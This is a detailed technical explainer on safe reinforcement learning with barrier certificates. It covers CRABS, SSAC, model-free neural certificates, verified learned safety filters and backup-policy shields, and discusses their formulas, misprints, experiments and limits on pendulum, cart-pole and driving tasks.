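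CRABS aims for zero violations both during and after training. In the March 2022 revision, Luo and Ma added the word "empirically" to this goal, along with the footnote disclaiming an end-to-end formal guarantee. They attribute the lack of a guarantee to the uncertainty estimates of neural networks and to the non-convex optimisation problems the method has to solve, in which a solver can miss the true optimum.

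### Three requirements

Luo and Ma write the certificate as h, with h ≥ 0 on the side to be kept, so h = −φ. Let π be a fixed policy and let T̂(x, u) be the set of next states that the learned model considers possible after action u in state x. The certificate must satisfy three requirements:

1. h(x_0) ≥ 0 at the starting state x_0.
2. h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(x′) ≥ 0 for every x′ in T̂(x, π(x)).

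If T̂ always contains the true next state, then by induction the system never leaves the region h ≥ 0 under π, and that region contains no unsafe states.

In the third requirement, both versions of the paper print h(s) instead of h(s′), where s is the current state and s′ is the next state. As printed, the condition would hold for every function, since it would only require h to be non-negative where it is already non-negative. The training formulas use the next state, so this is a misprint.

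### Building the first two requirements into the formula

A network trained on all three requirements at once might satisfy one at the expense of another. Luo and Ma therefore choose a form that satisfies the first two whatever the network's weights are:

h(x) = 1 − softplus(f(x) − f(x_0)) − B(x), where softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z).

Here f is a neural network, not the dynamics. The engineer writes B using only the user's limits, so that B is close to 0 at safe states and greater than 1 at unsafe ones.

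At the starting state, the softplus term is ln 2, so h(x_0) is about 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. At an unsafe state, B exceeds 1 and the softplus term is positive, so h is negative. Where B = 0, h ≥ 0 holds exactly when f(x) ≤ f(x_0) + 0.54. The network thus determines which safe states belong to the certified region, but it cannot add an unsafe one. Training must make it exclude the irrecoverable states.

This works only if B is correct. For an angle limit |θ| ≤ θ_max, Luo and Ma give B = max(0, 100(|θ|/θ_max − 1)) and state that B equals 1 at the limit. But the formula gives 0 there and reaches 1 only when the angle exceeds the limit by 1%. With a limit of 1.5 radians, angles up to 1.515 could therefore count as certified. Changing the second argument of the max to 1 + 100(|θ|/θ_max − 1) would make B equal 1 at the limit.

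The formula assumes a single starting state. If episodes start at random within a known region, a variant removes the softplus term throughout that region, which makes h about 1 there. The third requirement can then be met only if the policy can stay safe from every state in that region.

### Collecting data with a fallback

CRABS works in rounds. In each round, it collects trajectories, refits the dynamics model, retrains the certificate and improves the policy.

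The policy network outputs a mean action and a spread. The certified policy always takes the mean action, while the exploration policy adds random noise scaled by the spread. At every time step, the safeguard draws 100 noisy actions and computes for each

U(x, u) = the largest value of −h(x′) over all x′ in T̂(x, u).

If U ≤ 0, every predicted next state lies in the certified region, and the safeguard may execute the action. If none of the 100 actions passes, it executes the certified policy's mean action, which is acceptable because of the third requirement. CRABS therefore always has a safe action available, whereas ISSA has to search for one and may need a grid to find it. But CRABS does not look for the safe action closest to a nominal action.

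The intended threshold for the test is 0, although both versions of the paper print the test as U ≤ 1. In the appendix of the revised version, Luo and Ma say that the safeguard rejects every action with U > 0. With a threshold of 1, it would accept an action whose predicted next state has h = −1. That state lies outside the certified region and may be unsafe, so the induction would fail. The 1 is probably left over from an earlier notation, since the training objective still contains a function L_φ that neither version defines. If L_φ stood for 1 − h, then L_φ ≤ 1 would mean the same as h ≥ 0.

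The noisy policy stays close to the certified one, so most of its proposed actions should pass the safety check. If the fallback replaced them too often, the data would cover only what the certified policy already does.

### Five models of the dynamics

The dynamics model consists of five neural networks trained on all the data collected so far. Each predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the next state. The networks differ only in their random initial weights and the random batches of data they train on. CRABS discards the variances and takes the five means as the set T̂(x, u).

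The car from the earlier sections shows how the certified region can grow with such a model. Suppose its starting policy never drives faster than 2 m/s. The five networks then have no data on hard braking at 20 m/s, and their predictions of the braking power might range from 3 to 7 m/s². For a policy that brakes fully, the certificate has to hold for the lowest value, so at 20 m/s it must require 67 metres of free road before the two-metre line. As the car tries slightly higher speeds within the certified region, the predictions move closer together. Once they range from 4.8 to 5.2 m/s², about 42 metres are enough, close to the 40 metres the car actually needs.

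The car can learn how much road it needs to stop without ever braking too late. But the networks must predict correctly slightly beyond the states they have seen, and the agent's knowledge of danger comes entirely from that extrapolation. Luo and Ma argue that local extrapolation is enough, because each round adds data near the edge of the region and the next round can start from there.

### Training the certificate on its worst states

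The third requirement has to hold at every state in the certified region. CRABS trains h adversarially. One optimisation searches for the state where U(x, π(x)) is largest, which is where the requirement fails most badly, and another changes the network to reduce that value. Luo and Ma contrast this with an earlier method by Richards and colleagues (2018), which checks a grid of states. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100 million in four.

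Training can remove a failure by raising h at the predicted next state, which brings that state into the certified region, or by lowering h at the current state, which takes the current state out. The gradient has a term for each. The published version applied the second term everywhere, but the revised version applies it only when the worst state lies on the boundary h = 0, where lowering h slightly is enough to exclude it.

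Finding the worst state is itself a hard optimisation problem with many local maxima. If CRABS simply followed the gradient uphill from many starting points, many of the searches would end at the same maximum. It therefore uses the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which adds randomness to the climb. A candidate state x moves to

x + τ∇log p(x) + √(2τ)·ζ,

where τ is the step size, ζ is random normal noise and p is a probability density that is highest where U is large. The algorithm then accepts or rejects the move by a rule that keeps the candidates distributed according to p. CRABS maintains 10,000 candidates in this way. Because h changes little in a single training step, it continues from the previous candidates instead of starting afresh. Candidates that leave the certified region return to it by gradient descent.

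The pseudocode has two more errors that matter for reimplementation. The density penalizes states inside the certified region instead of those outside it, and the acceptance rule is reversed. The surrounding text describes both correctly.

### Enlarging the region and improving the policy

Excluding states is an easy way to satisfy the third requirement, so the certified region could shrink until exploration became impossible. To counter this, Luo and Ma add the term

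λ · E[max(0, ĥ(x) − h(x))]

to the training objective, where ĥ is the certificate from the previous round and λ = 0.001. The term is positive wherever the new certificate is lower than the old one. If it were zero everywhere, the new region would contain the old one. With such a small weight, it encourages growth without enforcing it. CRABS also estimates the average only from its current candidate states.

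CRABS improves the policy with a modified version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the return of each action and favours somewhat random policies. For any action with U > 0, CRABS replaces the estimated return with a large negative number, so that the exploration policy learns not to propose actions the safeguard would reject. CRABS also runs an adversarial step, which searches for certified states where the policy's mean action leads out of the certified region and adjusts the policy there. Luo and Ma credit this step, rather than the modified SAC, with keeping the policy certified.

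CRABS thus adapts the policy and the certificate to each other. The certificate only has to cover states near the paths of current and past policies, so the network doesn't waste capacity on distant states with low rewards.

### Results on four tasks

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on two simulated systems. One is a pendulum that a motor must keep from falling, with two state variables (angle and angular speed). The other is a pole hinged on a moving cart, with four state variables. An episode ends at the first violation.

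| Task | System | Safe states | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Pendulum | Angle up to 1.5 rad | −θ², highest when vertical |
| Tilt | Pendulum | Angle up to 1.5 rad | −(θ + 0.41)², highest at a tilt of 0.41 rad |
| Move | Pole on cart | Angle up to 0.2 rad, position up to 0.9 | Square of the cart's position |
| Swing | Pole on cart | Angle up to 1.5 rad, position up to 0.9 | θ², highest at large angles |

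In every task except Upright, the reward encourages the agent to approach unsafe states. In Tilt, the target is the largest angle at which the motor can still hold the pendulum. A pendulum at rest at 1 radian is safe by the user's definition, but it will fall whatever the motor does, so the certificate has to exclude a large part of the safe set.

CRABS had no violations in any of its four runs on each task, while all four comparison methods had many. SAC and CPO started from the same kind of safe policy as CRABS. Recovery RL learns a separate policy for escaping danger, and SQRL pre-trains an estimate of risk. These two methods instead received 40,000 recorded steps that included unsafe trajectories, and Luo and Ma did not count the violations in that data.

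Luo and Ma plot the number of unsafe episodes without listing exact totals, on scales that run to 200 for Upright, 300 for Tilt, 400 for Move and 600 for Swing. SAC, Recovery RL and SQRL had similar numbers on the first three tasks. On Swing, SAC had the fewest and Recovery RL the most. When Luo and Ma raised SAC's penalty for a violation from 30 to 100, it still had about 167 violations, and its total reward could stay below 2 after a million steps.

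Safety reduced reward on the two cart tasks, where SAC earned the most of the five methods. CRABS earned what Luo and Ma call reasonable rewards on all four tasks and learned faster than the others at first. They suspect that the strict safeguard caused the fast start, but they didn't test this separately. CRABS needed a lot of computation for such small systems. One run on a single graphics processor took about 12 hours for Upright, Tilt or Move and about 60 hours for Swing, including 33 hours of training certificates.

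### Where the starting policy came from

The violation counts for CRABS exclude the training that produced its initial safe policy. To get that policy, Luo and Ma ran SAC for 100,000 steps, checked the policy every 10,000 steps and took the first one that was safe. Ordinary SAC has no safeguard, so this training could cause violations. These are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine an engineer would have to supply the starting policy some other way, such as by writing a simple controller by hand.

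The claim that CRABS needs no offline data also needs qualification. For Move and Swing, Luo and Ma first trained the dynamics model on 500 safe trajectories, which they obtained by adding noise to the starting policy. They don't say whether they discarded any unsafe trajectories. The agent can collect this data itself instead of relying on an existing log, but it does so without the protection of a certificate. According to the pseudocode, the first round also collects data before CRABS has trained a certificate. The starting policy must therefore remain safe even when its actions are slightly wrong.

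In Swing, two of the six episodes in each round used uniformly random actions as proposals, which the safeguard had to filter. These episodes had no violations, which is better evidence that the safeguard works than violation-free episodes in which the policy stayed close to its certified behaviour.

### The hand-made certificate

To see whether learning the certificate was necessary, Luo and Ma replaced it with a fixed, hand-designed function g and kept the rest of the algorithm the same. The region g ≥ 0 contained the starting state and no unsafe states. This version earned little reward and had many violations. They suggest that the fallback sometimes found no action that kept the system in the region, and that the adversarial step hindered policy learning.

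But g was not a barrier certificate, because nothing ensured that it met the third requirement. Luo and Ma acknowledge this and say they only wanted to show how hard it is to guess a suitable region. The experiment shows that a plausible region inside the safe set is not enough, for the same reason that a car can be 32 metres from a wall and already unable to stop. It doesn't compare the learned certificate with one computed by an engineer who knows the pendulum's equations. A pendulum's motion is simple enough for such an engineer to compute a valid certificate, which might have done better than the learned one.

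### Agreement between models is not calibration

The proof requires T̂ to contain the true next state, but CRABS's T̂ consists of five points, and in a continuous state space the true state will almost never be one of them. The certificate can therefore protect the system only if h is also non-negative in a neighbourhood around those points, and CRABS does not calculate how large that neighbourhood must be.

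The five networks can also all make the same error, since they share a design and data. Suppose all five predict braking of 6 to 7 m/s² for the car at 20 m/s, while the true value is 5. The certificate could then allow the car to be 33 metres from the line at that speed, although it needs 40 to stop. Brakes that fade at high speed could cause this error, because data from slow driving would not show the fading.

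Luo and Ma show that in Move, the certified region grew over 15 rounds while the models came to agree in more states. This is expected if the method works as intended, but the result shows only how much the models agree, not how accurate they are. Luo and Ma call obtaining a calibrated model an open problem, especially for states unlike those in the data.

Later work estimates the model error more carefully. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) measures the error on separate calibration data and uses conformal prediction to turn those measurements into a bound that holds with a chosen probability. For a simulated car steering around an obstacle, the bound was 0.554 over ten seconds with 90% probability. The method trains a neural control barrier function using this bound as a margin.

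*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* resembles CRABS in testing a policy against several possible dynamics models, but it calculates how many are needed. If it draws M models from a prior distribution, one of them is close to the truth with probability 1 − δ as long as

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + c))).

Here n is the number of state variables, B now bounds how far the true dynamics may differ from the prior model, and c ≥ 0 grows with the required closeness. For n = 4, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, M is about 8,900 even with c = 0. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer models sufficed in the experiments. The result doesn't apply directly to CRABS, whose networks are fitted to data instead of drawn from a prior, but Luo and Ma have no corresponding result for their five networks.

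### A search can miss the worst state

Even with a perfect dynamics model, the third requirement would be known to hold only at the states the search has examined. If it failed in one part in 100,000 of the certified region, ten thousand states drawn uniformly at random would have a 90% chance of missing that part. MALA does better if U rises gradually towards the failure, because the candidates then climb towards it, but around a narrow peak they have no such slope to follow.

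CRABS also has no final check on the certificate. In the pseudocode, it trains the certificate for a fixed number of steps and begins the next round whether or not the worst value found is below zero. The policy then trains for 2,000 more steps before it next serves as the fallback. If the policy's mean action fails the test at some state, the safeguard executes that action anyway because it has no other fallback.

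Formal methods can close this gap when the equations are known. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a neural network on whole sets of states instead of single samples, and once the training loss reaches zero, a theorem guarantees that the network is a valid certificate. In the same paper's tests, FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded in only 70% of attempts on a six-dimensional system and 80% on an eight-dimensional one. Applied to CRABS, such a method could at best prove that the certificate is valid for the learned models, not that the models match the real system.

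### What four runs can show

An algorithm that had a violation in half of its runs would complete four clean runs in a row about 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, four clean runs on a task therefore rule out only failure rates above 53% per run. Pooling all 16 runs, as if the four tasks were interchangeable, lowers this limit to 17%.

Counting episodes gives a stricter limit, but episodes within a run depend on one another because they share the same models and certificates. Even if each run had 1,000 independent episodes, 4,000 episodes without a violation would still be compatible with a rate of about one violation per 1,300 episodes. The results show convincingly that CRABS has far fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, but there are too few results to show that it would be safe on a machine that must run for years.

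### Attempts to go beyond four dimensions

Luo and Ma chose small systems so that errors in a high-dimensional dynamics model would not obscure how well the certificate worked. In the revised version, they report that accurate and calibrated models were harder to learn in higher dimensions, even for states like those in the training data. They conclude that scaling up requires either better models or an algorithm that tolerates larger model errors.

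In a student project, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Flannery tried CRABS on two larger systems with 11 observed variables each: a double pendulum on a cart and a one-legged hopping robot. Both agents started from policies that SAC had made safe, but they unlearned their safe behaviour within a few rounds of CRABS. The double pendulum ran off its track or bent too far at the first joint, and the hopper almost stopped moving.

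Chen and Flannery completed only a few runs, with little tuning, and consider the result inconclusive. They suspect that the dynamics model did not cause it, because the five networks agreed closely in the states that the hopper visited. But the networks could have agreed on wrong predictions, so the model could still be the cause, as Luo and Ma would expect.

Other methods have reached higher dimensions by changing the problem. *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems* (2021) generates certificates alongside neural controllers for systems with up to 12 dimensions, but it is given the systems' dynamics instead of learning them from experience. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests a neural-network version of its method on a real remote-controlled race car with 45 observed variables and 60 control steps per second. The paper reports that the car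 improved on its starting policy and kept within its cost limit throughout learning, while a version that relied on the average of the networks' cost estimates incurred higher costs. However, the car began with a dataset of real trajectories, and the limit applied only to expected cost. The paper leaves constraints on every individual state to future work.

*Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate* drops the dynamics model and trains the certificate on transitions the policy has already collected.

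## Certificates learned from experience: zero violation only after training

ISSA tests each action in a simulator, and CRABS tests it on a learned model of the dynamics. A third group of methods uses neither and learns about safety by fitting neural networks to transitions the agent has already experienced, the same way reinforcement learning estimates returns. Because these methods don't check an action before the agent executes it, they accept some violations during training and aim for a policy that causes none after convergence.

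### Predicting the change in the safety index

Haitong Ma, Changliu Liu and colleagues introduced safe set actor-critic (SSAC) in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021, journal version 2024). SSAC keeps ISSA's safety index φ, with n = 2, k = 1 and σ = 0.04. If Safety Gym's Point robot can brake at 2.5 m/s², these values satisfy the continuous-time design rule for approach speeds up to about 1.1 m/s.

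ISSA queries a simulator to find out how an action would change φ. SSAC trains a network Q_c(x, u) to predict

q(x, u) = φ(x′) − max{φ(x) − η, 0},

where x′ is the next state. An action satisfies ISSA's constraint exactly when q ≤ 0. After each transition the agent can compute q itself, because φ depends only on distance and closing speed, and it observes both. The network then minimises the squared difference between its prediction and this value. Haitong Ma and colleagues compare this to learning a value function with a discount factor of zero, since only the next step counts. They also write that SSAC learns the safety index, but the engineer still designs φ, and the network learns only how actions change it.

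This lets the agent learn from near misses. When the small robot from the earlier example accelerated for one step from a state with φ just below zero, it was still 22 centimetres outside the forbidden circle, but q was already about 0.08. A cost that is positive only inside the circle would still have been zero, giving the agent nothing to learn from at that point.

The formula for the recorded cost mistakenly has φ(x) instead of φ(x′). With η = 0, as in the experiments, the printed version can never be positive, so an agent implemented from it would never detect a constraint violation. The training loss has the correct term.

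### A multiplier for each state

A constraint on the average of q would allow a large safety reserve in one state to offset a dangerous action in another. If q is −0.3 in one state and +0.1 in an equally frequent one, the average is −0.1, although the second action breaks the constraint. SSAC therefore trains a second network, Λ(x), that gives each state its own penalty weight, or multiplier. The policy minimises

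E[α log π(u|x) − Q(x, u) + Λ(x)·Q_c(x, u)],

where Q estimates the return and the first term, weighted by α, encourages random exploration. The multiplier network is trained in the opposite direction, to increase Λ(x)·Q_c(x, u). The multiplier grows in states where the policy's actions break the constraint and shrinks where they satisfy it with room to spare.

Suppose that in the robot's state, accelerating is worth 2 more in return than full braking, and that q is about −0.03 for braking and 0.08 for accelerating. Leaving the exploration term aside, the policy selects braking only once Λ exceeds about 19. Until then it selects acceleration, and the robot carries this out because SSAC has no safeguard between the policy and the system. Several such steps in a row can cause a violation, even if one would not.

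Haitong Ma and colleagues prove that the policy and the multipliers converge to a local optimum. They assume that every state has an action that satisfies the constraint, and that the policy learns much faster than the multipliers, though their formula for the second assumption swaps the two learning rates. The theorem doesn't cover the policies before convergence. The experiments also don't meet the learning-rate assumption. The policy's rate falls from 0.00003 to 0.000001, with one update every 3 gradient steps, and the multipliers' rate falls from 0.00005 to 0.000005, with one update every 12. Averaged over the gradient steps, the multipliers' rate is 0.4 times the policy's at the start and 1.25 times at the end.

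A converged policy stays safe only if it satisfies the constraint in every state it can reach. SSAC uses two approximate networks to enforce the constraint on states drawn from past experience, so rarely visited states have little influence on training.

*Certificated Actor-Critic* (2025) starts from a given control barrier function and defines a safety reward that is zero whenever an action satisfies the barrier condition. The value function for this reward measures safety over the whole future, not just the next step, and a value of exactly zero means that the policy stays safe from that state on. However, a neural network rarely estimates this value exactly, and discounting can hide distant violations. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation 500 steps ahead counts less than 1% as much as an immediate one.

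### Safety Gym and a simulated intersection

Haitong Ma and colleagues tested SSAC with the Point robot in four Safety Gym environments, using five random seeds. Its converged policies had no violations, whereas CPO and two Lagrangian methods still had a few, even with a cost limit of zero. SSAC did have violations early in training. Ma and colleagues describe these as few and plot them as curves, but don't give totals.

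ISSA earned a similar reward in these environments but learned more slowly. Haitong Ma and colleagues suggest that SSAC's early violations may have given it more rewarding experience. If so, SSAC learned faster partly because it visited unsafe states that a safeguard would have kept it from reaching.

The second task was to drive a car through an intersection, modelled on a real one, in the traffic simulator SUMO. The policy sets the steering wheel angle and an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². Two circles cover each car, so there are four distances to control for every nearby car, each with its own multiplier. ISSA could not run here because it has to return the vehicles to an earlier state to test actions, and SUMO cannot do that. SSAC could still run because it needs only the transitions that occur as the car drives.

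SSAC finished the driving task about as well as the other methods, but its cost rate was still about 0.5%. If this is a share of time steps, SSAC averaged about one violation per 200-step episode. Haitong Ma and colleagues attribute the violations to the simulator, in which other cars occasionally drove into SSAC's car after it had stopped, and they still claim zero violation in all environments. By the user's definition, though, a state is unsafe whichever car causes the collision. A stationary car about to be hit may also have no action that satisfies the constraint, which would violate the theorem's first assumption.

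They then ran the trained policy on an autonomous-vehicle controller built on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier. In this hardware-in-the-loop test, a PC simulated the traffic and sent observations to the controller, which returned steering and acceleration commands. During a left turn across the path of a fast oncoming car, SSAC's policy either braked slightly and passed or waited for the other car. The policy trained with CPO collided in the example shown.

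Haitong Ma and colleagues also added noise to the observations. At the highest noise level, the standard deviation was 0.2 metres for the other cars' positions, 0.2 m/s for their speeds and 5.6 degrees for their headings. The largest value of q remained zero, so the policy still satisfied the constraint. The test shows that the policy can run on vehicle hardware and tolerate this much noise. However, no training took place on the controller, and the car's tyres and the traffic were simulated.

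To reduce the early violations, Haitong Ma and colleagues propose learning the changes in φ before the agent acts in the real world. Such pre-training can itself be dangerous. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a method that deliberately lets the agent explore unsafe states during pre-training. The agent then starts learning its actual task with an estimate of the danger.

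### Learning the certificate from transitions

SSAC still requires an engineer to write a valid safety index. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) replace that index with a neural barrier certificate in *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate*. They train the certificate together with the policy by penalising violations of the barrier properties on transitions the policy has collected.

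A loss of this kind has one penalty for each property. With a small margin m > 0 and η between 0 and 1, typical penalties are:

- max{0, m − φ(x)} at unsafe states, which pushes φ above zero there;
- max{0, m + φ(x)} at states that should belong to the certified region, such as starting states;
- max{0, φ(x_{t+1}) − (1 − η)φ(x_t)} on recorded transitions, which penalises leaving the region.

The user's φ0 identifies the unsafe states, so the agent can compute the first penalty without visiting them. But φ0 does not identify the irrecoverable states. For the car 32 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the direct evidence that its state is irrecoverable is a recorded run in which it brakes fully and still crosses the two-metre line. Without such a run, the network has to extrapolate from other speeds and distances. SSAC's hand-written index includes the closing speed, so it gives a warning from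 the first training step, whereas a newly initialised network gives none.

### From one step to several

Penalties on single steps spread this warning slowly. Under full braking, the car crosses the line after 2 seconds, or 20 time steps. The first penalty makes φ positive beyond the line. The third penalty can then raise φ in the state just before the line, and so on backward, one state at a time. Each update relies on the network's current estimate of φ at the next state, and that estimate may be wrong.

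Yang and colleagues therefore extend the condition to several steps. If the one-step condition φ(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η)φ(x_t) holds at every step, applying it n times gives

φ(x_{t+n}) ≤ (1 − η)^n φ(x_t).

With n = 20, the recorded run connects the state at 32 metres directly to the unsafe state. Because φ is positive there, the condition fails for any φ(x_t) ≤ 0, and the loss pushes the earlier state out of the certified region.

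Yang and colleagues report that the multi-step loss balances bias and variance and improves safety and performance. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, explain this trade-off for a related kind of certificate, which proves that a system settles at a target state. Over short horizons, the loss depends heavily on the network's estimates, which are inaccurate early in training. Over long horizons, it uses more real data but also accumulates more randomness. Their method combines several horizons, with weights set by a factor between 0 and 1.

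A long horizon has another disadvantage if the policy has changed since the agent collected the data. An importance weight corrects for the change by multiplying together the ratios of each recorded action's new probability to its old one. Over 20 actions, the weight is 6.7 if the new policy is 10% more likely to choose each action, and 0.12 if it is 10% less likely. *MSACL* caps each ratio at 1 to keep the weights from growing too large.

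Yang and colleagues also use an importance weight in the policy update, where they enforce the multi-step condition with the Lagrangian method. Without a model, the algorithm cannot calculate how a different action would have changed φ. Instead, it multiplies the observed violation of the condition by the importance weight and reduces the product by making the recorded actions less likely. The agent therefore has to take a harmful action before it can learn from it in this way.

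On its own, the multi-step condition is also weaker than the one-step condition, because it can hold between x_t and x_{t+20} even if the system was unsafe at a step in between. Formal methods close this gap with additional conditions. In a k-inductive certificate, φ may rise slightly in one step but not over k steps, and it must be high enough at unsafe states that the temporary rises cannot lead there. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) trains such a certificate with a verifier that returns counterexamples, and the network must then satisfy the conditions at those points.

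### What "near-zero" leaves open

Yang and colleagues tested their algorithm on classic control tasks, robot collision avoidance in Safety Gym and simulated driving in MetaDrive. They report near-zero violations and high reward compared with other methods. They also report that the certificates correctly identified the feasible regions (the sets of viable states) on several tasks. According to *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the size of a policy's feasible region also affects reward, because the policy can be optimal only if that region contains the optimal trajectories.

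The abstract claims near-zero rather than zero violations, and it doesn't specify whether the claim covers training or only the final policy. Nothing in the training procedure would prevent a first violation.

A low loss doesn't prove the final policy is safe either, because training checks the barrier conditions only at sampled states, as in CRABS. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020) notes that zero loss over all states would prove the certificate valid, but zero loss on samples may not. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) warns that a barrier trained with soft penalties may not be a valid certificate. It proposes monitoring changes in the barrier during deployment and stopping the system if necessary. Stopping early prevents more exits from the safe set but leaves less data for correcting the barrier.

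### A safeguard trained by penalties and verified afterwards

Another option is to verify the result of training before using it. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, train a safeguard that can correct the actions of any controller. It imitates a predictive safety filter, which plans several actions ahead with a linear model of the system, requires every predicted state to be safe and executes the first action of the plan. This planning is a quadratic program:

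minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + b ≥ 0.

The vector y contains the planned actions, and P and q keep the first one close to the nominal action. H and b normally come from the model. Yin and colleagues instead learn H and the coefficients of b = Wx + b₀ by trial and error with PPO. The safeguard is a network that performs a fixed number of solver steps, for example ten.

During training, the safeguard receives a fixed penalty for each step in an unsafe state, however large the violation. It receives further penalties for large corrections and for violations severe enough to end the episode. It also receives a bonus for leaving the nominal action almost unchanged and another for each step it survives. Without the survival bonus, it might learn to end an episode early to avoid later penalties. The safeguard thus learns from violations during training, but Yin and colleagues don't count these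 and give violation rates only for the trained safeguard.

The table shows the percentage of steps with a violation on a simulated pole on a cart. The nominal controller either keeps the system at a fixed point or follows a path up to the safety limit, with noise of the given mean added to its actions.

| Task and mean noise | No safeguard | Model-based filter | Ordinary neural network | Learned quadratic program |
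|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point, 5 | 78.67 | 0 | 7.37 | 0 |
| Fixed point, 8 | 85.31 | no solution | 9.56 | 0 |
| Path, 5 | 23.31 | 68.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Path, 8 | 97.33 | no solution | 0.67 | 0 |

The model-based filter used linearised equations, while the simulated system was nonlinear. On the path with noise of 5, the filter did worse than no safeguard. The learned quadratic program had no violations in any test. Each setting had 100 episodes, so at 95% confidence the failure rate could still be as high as 3% per episode.

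Verification covers cases that such tests miss. For a system with dynamics x′ = Ax + Bu and a polyhedral set of states Gx ≤ c, Yin and colleagues search for the state and nominal action that bring the next state furthest outside the set. If the worst-case next state is still inside, the set is forward invariant under the safeguard, whatever action the controller proposes. To make this search a single optimisation problem, they replace the safeguard's quadratic program with the equations that its solution must satisfy.

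Suppose a system has dynamics x′ = x + u and a safe range from −0.5 to 0.5, but training produced the constraints −0.5 ≤ 0.9x + u ≤ 0.5. At x = 0.5, the safeguard allows u = 0.05, which moves the system to 0.55, outside the safe range. A test finds this error only if the controller proposes such an action close to the limit, whereas the worst-case search considers every state and every proposal.

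The search is a non-convex problem and hard to solve exactly. Yin and colleagues suggest using sum-of-squares programming to bound the worst case. If the bound lies inside the set, the safeguard passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be too pessimistic.

Although training needs no model, this verification requires the exact matrices A and B. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the nonlinear pole on a cart in the table. The theorem also assumes that the solver reaches the exact solution, which may take more than ten steps. If the learned constraints contradict each other in some state, no solution exists there, however many steps the solver takes. The worst-case search leaves such states out, so a separate check must show that a solution exists throughout the set. The search also doesn't check whether the motors can deliver the chosen action. Yin and colleagues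 don't report a verification result for any of their trained safeguards.

A safeguard that passed all these checks could protect another policy from the first training step onward, as long as the system starts inside the verified set. The safeguard itself would still have to be trained where violations do no harm.

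## Backup policies: exploring only where a way back exists

For many machines, an engineer can write a simple controller that brings the machine to rest, even if nobody knows how to write one that does the task. A safeguard can use this controller as its backup policy. For each proposed action, the safeguard predicts what would happen if the backup policy took over immediately afterwards. It allows the action only if the machine would reach a known resting region without passing through an unsafe state.

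### Braking as a way back

The car from the earlier sections can brake at 5 m/s² and must stay two metres from a wall. Its backup policy is full braking, and its resting region is all safe states with zero speed. Suppose it is driving at 20 m/s, 60 metres from the wall, and the learning policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The car would then be 2 metres closer and moving at 20.2 m/s, and full braking would stop it after another 41 metres, about 17 metres from the wall, so the safeguard allows the action. If the car started 44 metres from the wall, the same action followed by full braking would stop it 1.2 metres away, less than the required two metres. The safeguard therefore rejects the action and brakes immediately, which stops the car 4 metres from the wall.

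To write this as a barrier function, let x_τ be the state after the backup policy has run for a time τ from state x, and let φ_b(x) ≤ 0 describe the resting region. With a prediction horizon T,

φ(x) = max{ the largest φ0(x_τ) for τ between 0 and T, φ_b(x_T) }.

Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) prove in *Backup Control Barrier Functions* that a system can stay in the set φ ≤ 0 forever, provided that the backup policy keeps it in the resting region once it arrives. If the backup policy succeeds from x, it also succeeds from every later state on its path, because the rest of that path is still safe. So whenever the safeguard rejects an action, it can use a backup manoeuvre that it has already checked.

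For the car, φ equals v²/(2b) − (d − 2), the barrier function from the first section, as long as T is long enough for the car to stop. Simulating the braking gives the value of φ at the current state without anyone having to derive this formula. This matters most for systems with many state variables, because Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, the standard numerical method for computing the largest invariant set, typically fails with more than four, according to Chen and colleagues.

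The set φ ≤ 0 depends on the backup policy and the horizon. The table gives the clearance the car needs outside the two-metre line.

| Braking by the backup policy | Horizon | Clearance at 10 m/s | Clearance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 5 s | 25 m | never allowed |
| 2 m/s² | 10 s | 25 m | 100 m |
| 5 m/s² | 2 s | 10 m | never allowed |
| 5 m/s² | 4 s | 10 m | 40 m |

With the gentle backup policy, the learning policy cannot explore most of the road at high speed, even though the car's brakes are strong enough to make this safe. Lengthening the horizon helps only until it is long enough for the car to stop.

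### From switching to the smallest correction

The simplest safeguard of this kind, model predictive shielding, switches between the two policies, as in the example. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) traces the approach back to a first test on a pole on a cart, with no random disturbances. A later version handles disturbances by sampling, and another looks for the way back that earns the most reward.

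Backup control barrier functions change the nominal action as little as possible instead of replacing it. They use the quadratic program from the first section, with one condition for each of several points along the predicted backup path. Unlike the linear safety layer, this program is guaranteed to have a solution when φ ≤ 0, even with limited motors. Chen and colleagues prove this by showing that the backup policy's own action satisfies every condition.

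The proof still requires the resting region to be invariant. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) notes that in earlier applications, researchers typically chose this region by physical intuition and did not necessarily verify that the backup policy keeps the system inside it.

### RLBUS: training another backup policy

A hand-made backup policy often works only near a resting point. Rabiee and Safari (2023) address this in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* with the Reinforcement Learning Backup Shield (RLBUS), which they presented at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in 2025. RLBUS starts with several hand-made backup policies, each with its own small resting region, and adds a neural network as another backup policy. It certifies a state if at least one backup policy leads from there to a resting region.

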